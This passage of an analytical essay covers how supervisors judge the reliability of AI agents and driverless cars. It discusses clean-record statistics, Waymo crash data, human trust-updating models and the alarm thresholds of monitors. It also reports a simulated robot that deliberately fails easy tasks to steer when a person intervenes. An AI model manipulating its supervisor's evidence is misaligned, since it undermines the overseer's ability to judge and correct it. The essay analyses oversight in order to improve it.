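Experiments can separate the two explanations more directly by planting errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. It then rewrote the record of their earlier answers to include a chosen share of mistakes, while keeping the task equally hard. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, so earlier errors caused later ones. Some decline remained even with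 a perfect history, which the paper attributes to the length of the conversation. The planted mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering. The causal effect is therefore real in some systems, but it would be unsafe to assume it in today's coding agents, most of which reason first.

The distinction matters a great deal for the supervision policy that Yan and colleagues derive. In their simulation, a program learns when a human should take control from an AI agent, using a tally of recent incidents that fades over time. Human checking makes one incident less likely to trigger another but doesn't change the background rate. When the simulation started under AI control, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −95.0 for the same method without the tally and −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout (higher is better). Because the simulated incidents trigger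 one another by design, this result can't show that real ones do.

The policy is also sensitive to that assumption. It put the human in control 46% of the time at the standard strength of triggering, 74% when triggering was 50% stronger, and 1% when it was 50% weaker. A supervisor who mistook a hard session for one where errors trigger more errors could therefore spend much of the day on checks that prevent little. If errors do trigger more errors, correcting the first one and clearing it from the agent's working notes should help. If the session is just hard, the agent would keep failing after the reset, and the supervisor would do better to give the task to someone else.

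## How long must a clean record be before it shows that an agent is safe?

Supervisors often have no failures to learn from. A clean record puts an upper limit on how often an agent is likely to fail, though it can't show that the agent never fails. A few hundred tasks without a failure may set a useful limit for everyday faults, but for rare and serious ones, such as deaths on the road, developers may need a longer record than they can collect before release.

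### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of completing $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the highest failure rate that still fits the record solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

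The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. By this rule of three, 100 clean tasks put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%, and 300 clean tasks put it at about 1%. Ruling out a 10% failure rate takes 29 clean tasks, but ruling out a rate of one task with unauthorised deletions in every 10,000 takes about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that an agent whose true failure rate is at or above the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent's rate is below the limit also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%. Suppose nine in ten agents are faulty and fail 10% of their tasks, while the rest fail 2%. An agent with 29 clean tasks would still have a 43% chance of being faulty.

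The tasks must also be independent, so repeated attempts at the same task, such as GPT-5-mini's ten at each chemical, shouldn't all count towards $n$.

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one, which the same fleet could drive in about two months.

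Safe fleets can easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. For a fleet as dangerous as human drivers, the chance is 5%. After a single death, the upper limit on the death rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the company needs 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

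Showing that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.20 in 2024.

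### Adding what the developer already knows

Kalra and Paddock concluded that road tests alone can't establish safety before release. Developers also have other evidence, such as simulations and checks on the backup system that brings a car to a safe stop. They can use Bayesian methods to include this evidence in the prior, but a complete prior contains far more detail than anyone can justify, and that detail strongly affects the answer when there are few or no failures.

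Standard priors that are meant to be neutral still make strong assumptions. Under a uniform prior, every death rate per mile from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so a new self-driving car has about a one in 92 million chance of being as safe as a human driver. Under the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, the chance is about one in 15,000.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few beliefs and then assumes the worst prior that fits them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked through the case of driverless cars:

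1. The assessor states the beliefs that the evidence supports. In their example, the assessor has confidence $\theta = 90\%$ that the car meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, a death rate one hundredth of the human one. The assessor is also certain that no car can do better than one death in $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.
2. The assessor states the claim to be tested: the death rate is no higher than the human rate, $p = 1.09$ per 100 million miles.
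3. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the method picks the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim once the record is known. For a clean record, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at $\epsilon$, because an even safer car would have been more likely to produce the record. The other 10% goes just above $p$. There the claim is false, but only barely, so a clean record does as little as possible to rule it out.
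4. Bayes' rule updates this two-point prior after $n$ miles without a death:

$$\text{confidence in the claim} = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the engineering goal reaches 95% after 69 million clean miles. Starting from 10% takes 476 million. The table compares these distances with those from other methods and also shows the distances the same formulas give if one death occurs.

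| Method | Million miles needed with no deaths | Million miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 | 435 |
| Uniform prior | 275 | 435 |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 | 358 |
| Conservative, 90% confidence in the goal | 69 | 1,555 |
| Conservative, 10% confidence in the goal | 476 | 1,958 |

The requirement is as low as 69 million miles mainly because the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The miles only have to raise that confidence to 95%, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death. An assessor who started at 50% would need 273 million miles, almost the same as under the classical method, and one who started at 95% would need none. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence before the car has been on the road. Zhao and colleagues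 suggest that a simple, thoroughly verified backup system might support such confidence, but they say that this needs more research.

After a death, the worst prior places its 90% at the floor of one death in $10^{15}$ miles instead of at the engineering goal, because a car that safe would almost never have killed anyone. The requirement rises to more than 1.5 billion miles, but it would be about 920 million with a floor of one death in $10^{12}$ miles. The floor made no difference while the record was clean, so I would trust the method more for clean records than for records with one failure, unless the assessor has good evidence for the floor. Redesigning the car after a death may also make the earlier data obsolete, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

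The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the prior that gives the lowest chance of no failures over a set number of future uses. This prior differs from the one that gives the least confidence in a limit on the failure rate, and an assessor who uses one in place of the other can be too optimistic.

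Vague records can also lead assessors to overestimate safety. A car's safety monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when it should, and some logs record that it failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

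### Waymo's record

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The results for each city are consistent with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

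A Poisson count of 3 has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 3 and the 58 expected from the human benchmark. If that benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

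Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for statistically significant results. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three crashes were fatal. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the 95% upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. With one death, the limit would be 1.75. In either case, the record would not prove that Waymo's death rate is lower than the national one.

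A local benchmark would be easier to beat. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, collected police data on human drivers for the four urban areas where Waymo ran driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. Away from freeways, drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher partly because it counts each driver involved rather than each death, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts twice. Against this benchmark, Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence only if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash.

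### Choosing the comparison

IIHS used these data for its own study of Waymo, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026). The study started with 1,692 federal crash reports on driverless and test vehicles from several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that were off public roads, under manual control or not real crashes left 736. The researchers then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

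| Study and type of crash | Miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or worse | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Waymo, any reported injury | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| IIHS, police-reportable | 50.0 | 64 | 203 | 68% |
| IIHS, injury | 50.0 | 14 | 74 | 81% |

The 95% interval for the 68% figure is 60% to 75%. The two studies' injury results are broadly similar, but the studies aren't independent, because IIHS's 50 million miles are an early part of Waymo's total and Waymo supplied the mileage. IIHS adds an outside judgement of which crashes count.

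In Austin, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was about 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on 2 crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the Austin result is no more informative than Atlanta's clean record.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo raises the police figure to allow for unreported crashes, but that explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo used local data and gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. Waymo's approach to location seems fairer, since it compares cars driving in the city centre with others driving there.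 Even with the lower benchmark, IIHS's figures imply that Waymo's cars have about 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 90% by Waymo's estimate.

People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless-car companies must report far more, including trivial bumps until 2025, so raw counts make their cars look worse than they are. Waymo corrects for this when it estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the correction, the figure would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct its figure for serious injuries, so it may be understating its advantage there.

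Both studies leave out freeways, so neither can show how safe Waymo's cars are on them. In the IIHS data, 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Even on the other roads, nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

Empty cars also lower the injury count, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in IIHS's comparison had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain most of the gap, though, because airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

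The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for judging what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic. But a rate below that average doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person, and Teoh and colleagues caution that it doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

### When the software changes

Waymo's total combines all its software and hardware versions. More than four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later, so the oldest versions have little influence, but the latest one may have driven only a small share. If an update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about three serious crashes in 14 million miles. Waymo drives just over 4 million miles a week, so it would cover that distance in three to four weeks. If an update raised only the death rate to the human level,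 three deaths could take more than a year at RAND's benchmark rate, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

How much the old miles count as evidence for a new version depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover such updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim for that version under the strong prior. If the assessor is certain that the update made the car no less safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) takes a similar approach to a car that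 was tested in a city in autumn and winter and keeps driving there in spring and summer.

A longer clean record for the old version of a car doesn't always help show that the updated version is safe. At first, more clean miles make both versions look safer. But once the old record is extremely good, the worst case is that the old version was exceptionally safe and the update made it less so, which the old miles can't rule out. The assessor must then rely on miles driven by the new version, or on tests that compare the two versions directly. A long run of improvements isn't enough either, because any single update can make the car worse, and a forecast based on past trends won't change until failures start to appear.

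Companies can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before every release, so they may have to expand in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a version of this called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small fleet gathers evidence while few people are exposed to the risk, and its clean miles justify a larger fleet. A uniform prior gives a rough idea of how fast the fleet can expand. After $n$ clean miles, the chance that the next $m$ miles are also clean is about $n/(n+m)$. A fleet with 19 million clean miles therefore has about a 95% chance of driving the next million without a failure, but about a 50% chance of driving another 19 million without one.

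## How do people revise their judgement after each success or failure?

Bayes' rule specifies how much an agent's record should change a supervisor's opinion. To measure how much opinions actually change, researchers need to question people after every outcome, because a steady learner and someone who had just seen a failure could give the same rating at the end of a session. Experiments with such repeated questioning show that people's estimates follow an agent's true reliability, but lag behind it and depend heavily on the latest outcome.

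### Rating a ship classifier

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* and a companion paper from the same year, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students at the University of Western Australia identify ships on a map with help from a program. For each ship, the student chose one of six types, such as cargo vessel, and rated their confidence in that choice. The program then gave its own answer, which the student could accept or reject. Finally, the screen showed the correct answer, and the student set a slider between 0 and 100 for the chance that the program would be right about the next ship. The slider returned to 50 each time, so students had to set it again even if their opinion had not changed.

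In every group but one, the program's true reliability shifted during the session, and nobody told the students when.

| Experiment | Group | True reliability of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
| 2 | Start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
| 2 | Start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
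| 3 | Large, medium or small drop | 90% for 40 ships, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

On average, the ratings moved towards the true reliability after a shift but never fully reached it. The latest outcome had a large effect on them. Students who had seen the program perform poorly continued to rate it lower after it had recovered.

Students were more likely to accept the program's advice when they thought it more reliable than themselves. Someone who accepts more advice may therefore have gained confidence in the program or lost confidence in their own judgement. After a period of low reliability, students' ratings of the program also diverged from their acceptance of its advice.

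### Five kinds of learner

Strickland and colleagues later used these ratings to compare models of how people learn. They fitted each model separately to the data from each of 240 students, after excluding 20 others who seemed not to be engaged with the rating task.

The static Bayesian model is the beta-binomial model, applied to successes instead of failures. It treats the program's reliability as fixed and weighs all outcomes equally, so each new outcome changes the estimate less as the record grows.

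The delta rule keeps a running estimate and corrects it by a fixed share of each surprise:

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the estimate after outcome $t$, $x_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The estimate is a weighted average of the outcomes so far, with older ones counting for less.

The beta-binomial model and the delta rule react very differently to the same failure. The high group in the first experiment had seen 36 successes in 40 ships before its program became less reliable. With a uniform prior, the beta-binomial estimate at that point is 37/42, or 0.88, and one more failure lowers it to 37/43, or 0.86. A delta rule with an illustrative learning rate of 0.2 would lower the estimate from 0.88 to 0.70. The delta-rule estimate would then return to 0.88 after about four successes, compared with about seven for the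 beta-binomial estimate.

In the two-kernel delta rule, a person keeps two estimates, one updated slowly and one updated quickly. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large gap suggests that something has changed. In the high group, the average fitted learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 0.31. If someone with these values starts with both estimates at 90%, one failure lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap is just under the threshold, so the person reports 87%. After a second failure in a row, the fast estimate falls to 38% and the person reports that instead. One success then narrows the gap enough for the report to return to 85%. With the average values from the constant group, where the fast learning rate was higher, a single failure would lower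 the report from 90% to 50%.

Memory-sampling models assume that people recall particular experiences instead of keeping a running estimate. Strickland and colleagues tested three versions:

- The person recalls one past outcome, most likely a recent one, and bases the rating on it.
- The person recalls either the latest outcome or the average of all earlier ones.
- The person looks for earlier moments when the last few outcomes followed the same pattern, and expects whatever came next on those occasions. This version is called contingent sampling.

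In the change-point model, a person keeps an estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong. The person then decides that the program has changed, discards everything from before the change and starts counting again. They may also decide later that an earlier change never happened.

### Which model fits people best

Strickland and colleagues scored the models by how well they fitted the ratings, with a penalty for each extra parameter. The two-kernel rule scored best in seven of the eight groups. In the group that started with low reliability, it came second to the model in which people recall a single, usually recent outcome, but it scored best there too when one student with unusual ratings was excluded.

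Students differed widely in ways the group scores do not show. For 83% of them, one model was clearly the best, but which model it was varied between students. The table shows how these students divided among the models, giving the simple average over the eight groups and the lowest and highest group values.

| Best-fitting model | Average share | Range across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two-kernel delta rule | 31% | 17–48% |
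| No learning | 21% | 4–47% |
| Change-point | 15% | 4–37% |
| Delta rule | 13% | 5–22% |
| Recall of one, usually recent, outcome | 10% | 0–26% |
| Recall of the latest outcome or the average | 7% | 0–17% |
| Static Bayesian | 2% | 0–9% |
| Contingent sampling | Under 1% | 0–4% |

About one student in five is best described as not learning at all, even though the researchers had removed those who seemed disengaged. The share was highest, at 47%, in the group whose program's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70%. The researchers had told the third experiment's students that the program had been 90% reliable in the past, so a student who kept the slider near 90 would have been right for three-quarters of the session. Such a student may have missed the drop or may not have been trying to track it.

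The static Bayesian model fitted students in the constant group worse than a model with no learning, even though its central assumption was true for that group. The program was right about 75% of ships throughout, but the students kept reacting to individual outcomes. They had no way of knowing that its reliability was fixed, but reacting to the latest outcome made their forecasts worse. The researchers had set the number of correct answers in each block of ten ships in advance, so within a block a failure made a success on the next ship slightly more likely.

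The slider's design may have influenced these results. In earlier experiments by other researchers, the slider stayed at the person's previous answer, and people tended to leave it there and occasionally make large jumps, as the change-point model predicts. Resetting the slider to 50 removes the temptation to leave it alone, but could also pull answers towards 50. Strickland and colleagues found much the same ranking of models when they allowed for systematic distortion in how people report probabilities.

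The setting was also simpler than most supervision. The students had one task, saw the correct answer after every ship and made at most 160 ratings. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop updating their opinion for a while, and that experts with thousands of experiences may behave more like the change-point model.

### How much should the latest outcome count?

Giving extra weight to recent outcomes is sensible if an agent can change. In the second experiment, the program is either 95% or 55% reliable and switches between the two about once every 40 ships. An observer who knows this can make the best estimate with a hidden Markov model. After a long run of successes, this model gives a 93% probability that the next answer will be right. One failure lowers the probability to 81%, and a second in a row lowers it to 62%. The static model's estimate would barely change,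 so the students were right to react more strongly than that model does.

The static model also adapts more slowly as the record grows. Suppose a program falls from 95% to 55% reliability after 40 tasks. Ignoring the prior, the static estimate needs another 40 tasks to get halfway to the new level. If the fall came after 400 tasks, it would need another 400. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 gets halfway in about three tasks, however long the earlier record was. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack on a decision aid, after which an operator who learned like the static model would keep relying on the aid for far too long.

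Fast learning makes a supervisor's estimates less accurate when the agent's quality hasn't changed. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its outcomes are independent, the estimates from a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 keep varying around 75%, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. A simple average of 160 outcomes has a standard error of 3.4 points. A supervisor who used this delta rule would often believe that a steady agent had become better or worse.

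The two-kernel rule reduces this problem by using the slow estimate most of the time, but its switch is crude. In the worked example, two failures in a row lowered the report from 90% to 38%, far below the ideal observer's 62%, and one success almost completely restored it. Some of this difference arises because the ideal observer is given the two possible levels and how often the level changes, while the students were not. Someone who thought the program could fall to 30% would be right to react more strongly.

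### Models of trust in robots

Other researchers have fitted similar models to people's trust in robots. Trust is broader than perceived reliability, and it may change differently. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used data from 39 people who each completed 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats, but could see only one task at a time. A detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable warned them of threats. They rated their trust after every round.

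Guo and Yang's model is a beta distribution in which successes and failures can have different weights. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, it predicts

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a + w_s s}{a + b + w_s s + w_f f}$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the person's initial attitude, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ are the weights that the person gives to a success and a failure. With both weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary beta-binomial estimate of the success rate.

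For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes, which shows that they counted failures for more than they should. The common observation that trust falls further after a failure than it rises after a success does not show this by itself, because an unbiased learner follows the same pattern whenever the estimate is above 50%. At 90%, for example, a failure is nine times as surprising as a success and moves the beta-binomial estimate nine times as far.

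Unequal weights also produce an error that experience doesn't remove. If an agent's true reliability is $r$, trust in the model eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

In Guo and Yang's example, a success has a weight of 20 and a failure has a weight of 50, so trust in a 90% reliable agent settles at 78%, and trust in a 70% reliable one at 48%. Trust ratings aren't estimates of a success rate, so the gap between trust and reliability isn't necessarily a mistake. But people who weighted outcomes this way when judging reliability would underestimate it however long they watched. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be flawless.

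To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the detector's record, the other 38 people's data, and some of the person's own ratings (the first ten, then one in every ten). The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The predictions depended partly on the regular ratings, since the error rose to 0.085 when the model received a new one only every 25 rounds. Guo and Yang didn't compare the model with the simple guess that trust stays at its last reported level, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the detector's record.

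The study sorted its participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the detector's performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept rising and falling. "Disbelievers" had almost no trust in the detector throughout, however it performed.

Several differences may explain why a beta model did well here when the static Bayesian model did so badly with the ship classifier. The detector's reliability never changed during a session, and the beta model could give failures extra weight. The question was also different, since someone can think the next answer is more likely to be wrong without changing their general attitude to the machine.

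### Does a late failure matter less?

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a linear-Gaussian model. It predicts that a person's next level of trust $T_{t+1}$ will follow a normal distribution:

$$T_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(k_e T_t + c_e,\; \sigma_e)$$

The slope $k_e$, intercept $c_e$ and spread $\sigma_e$ depend on the event $e$ the person has just seen, such as a robot moving a bottle or dropping a glass. The delta rule is a special case with no random spread, in which the slope is always $1-\alpha$ and the intercept is $\alpha$ after a success and 0 after a failure.

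The linear-Gaussian and beta models differ on how much a failure late in a long record lowers trust. In the linear-Gaussian model, the effect depends only on the current level of trust, so a failure after 100 tasks lowers trust as much as one after ten if trust is the same. In Guo and Yang's beta model, the effect shrinks with experience. With their illustrative weights and no initial attitude, nine successes and one failure give a trust of 78%, and another failure lowers it to 64%. Ninety successes and ten failures also give 78%, but one more failure lowers it only to 77%. A person who learned like this would be slow to lose trust in an agent that broke down after a long good record.

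Chen and colleagues fitted their model to data from 222 people who watched videos of a robot clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. For each object, people could step in or let the robot continue. Their trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and failures lowered it more when it had been high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly, since they didn't find out what the robot would have done.

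In later tests in which the robot always succeeded, the same success raised trust more when it came earlier. This is compatible with the strong effect of the latest outcome in the ship experiments, because trust has more room to rise early on, while the newest outcome can still have the largest effect on a forecast of the next one. Chen and colleagues' participants saw only five objects, too few to show whether a failure would matter less after a hundred.

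The researchers then used the model to plan the robot's behaviour. People earned points for the team: 3 if the robot moved the glass safely, −9 if it broke the glass, and 0 if they stepped in. Letting the robot continue was worthwhile only if they thought it had more than a 75% chance of success. Failing to move a bottle carried no penalty, so people had no reason to step in. One version of the robot ignored trust and started with the glass, while the other moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. People made 31% fewer interventions on the glass with the robot that started with bottles in an online test of 201 people, and 71% fewer in a laboratory test of 20.

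Those people were right to let the robot continue, because it never failed. But three successes with bottles are weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass, and a clumsier robot could have earned the same trust. The researchers also simulated a robot that had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. If the person seemed too trusting, the highest-scoring plan was for the robot to drop bottles on purpose, so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. In both cases, the robot's choice of what to do first shaped the evidence the person had to learn from.

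### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, whereas people may work with a coding agent every day for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users change their supervision over time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% among users with around ten sessions.

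Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can reject a bad one and has little need to interrupt. But the growth of auto-approval probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If it did, and auto-approved sessions had the same number of turns as other sessions, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others.

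The figures show that behaviour differs with experience. They don't show that experienced users have more accurate beliefs about the agent. Several other explanations could account for at least part of the pattern:

- **Who remains.** The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have left early. The average would then rise even if no individual changed, just as a fleet seems to improve when its weaker machines drop out.
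- **A better agent.** Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users with more experience may therefore have been reacting to newer versions of the agent.
- **Settings and tasks.** The product asked for approval of each action by default, and some people may simply have taken time to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more guidance.

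Interruptions are an imperfect sign that the user has noticed a fault. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Of these, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). A user who often interrupts for such reasons can still miss a dangerous command.

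Similar behaviour can also conceal different beliefs. In *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018) had students at a US military school search buildings with a simulated robot that advised them whether each one was safe. The researchers then predicted each student's survey answers from those of the students who had responded most similarly to the robot's advice. This was more accurate than a prediction based on everyone's answers for 84% of students on the statement that the robot was capable of doing its tasks, but for only 67% on the statement that the student understood how the robot's camera worked. When the researchers used only the most common patterns of behaviour, the figures fell to 75% and 50%. Three students never put on protective gear, whatever the robot advised, which the researchers attributed to impatience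 with the time it took rather than a lack of trust.

Rising auto-approval may therefore reflect rising trust, but it is weak evidence that users know how often the agent fails or on which tasks. To test whether they know, researchers would need to ask users to forecast the agent's success before each task, as Hutchinson and colleagues did with ships, and compare the forecasts with the results. Approval settings have become even less informative since Anthropic made its automated check the default, because a new user can now stop approving individual actions without forming any opinion of the agent.

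## What does an alarm tell a supervisor?

A supervisor who has stopped checking every action relies on alarms to know when to look. But a monitor can be wrong, so an alarm is weaker evidence than an observed failure. When hazards are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms, and people who hear many of them may respond slowly or stop responding.

### The alarm threshold

Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no judgements made from ambiguous evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The clinic has to choose a threshold, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as a sign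 of disease. A lower threshold detects more disease but also flags more healthy eyes.

A monitor that watches an agent has the same problem. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which it sounds. (Some studies use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which can be a very different number.) Sensitivity measures how well the monitor separates hazards from safe periods, wherever the threshold lies. If its scores for both follow normal curves with the same spread, sensitivity is

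$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a $d'$ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Unless its designer improves the sensor or the software, moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other. The table shows three thresholds for this monitor when hazards occur in 1% of periods.

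| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true | Chance of a hazard during silence | Best if a miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73% | 1% | 42% | 1 in 360 | 8 false alarms |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 15% | 1 in 940 | 58 false alarms |
| Lenient | 99% | 27% | 3.5% | 1 in 7,200 | 1,200 false alarms |

The last column comes from a standard rule for choosing the threshold. If correct responses cost nothing, the monitor should sound whenever

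$$\text{likelihood ratio of the score} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

where $p$ is the base rate of hazards. The strict threshold might suit a robot that occasionally spoils a cheap part, and the lenient one an agent that could delete a company's database.

Designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. The rule above doesn't fully support this, because it assumes each false alarm does the same harm however many there are. If frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones, lowering the threshold can make the system detect more hazards while people respond to fewer of them.

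### When hazards are rare

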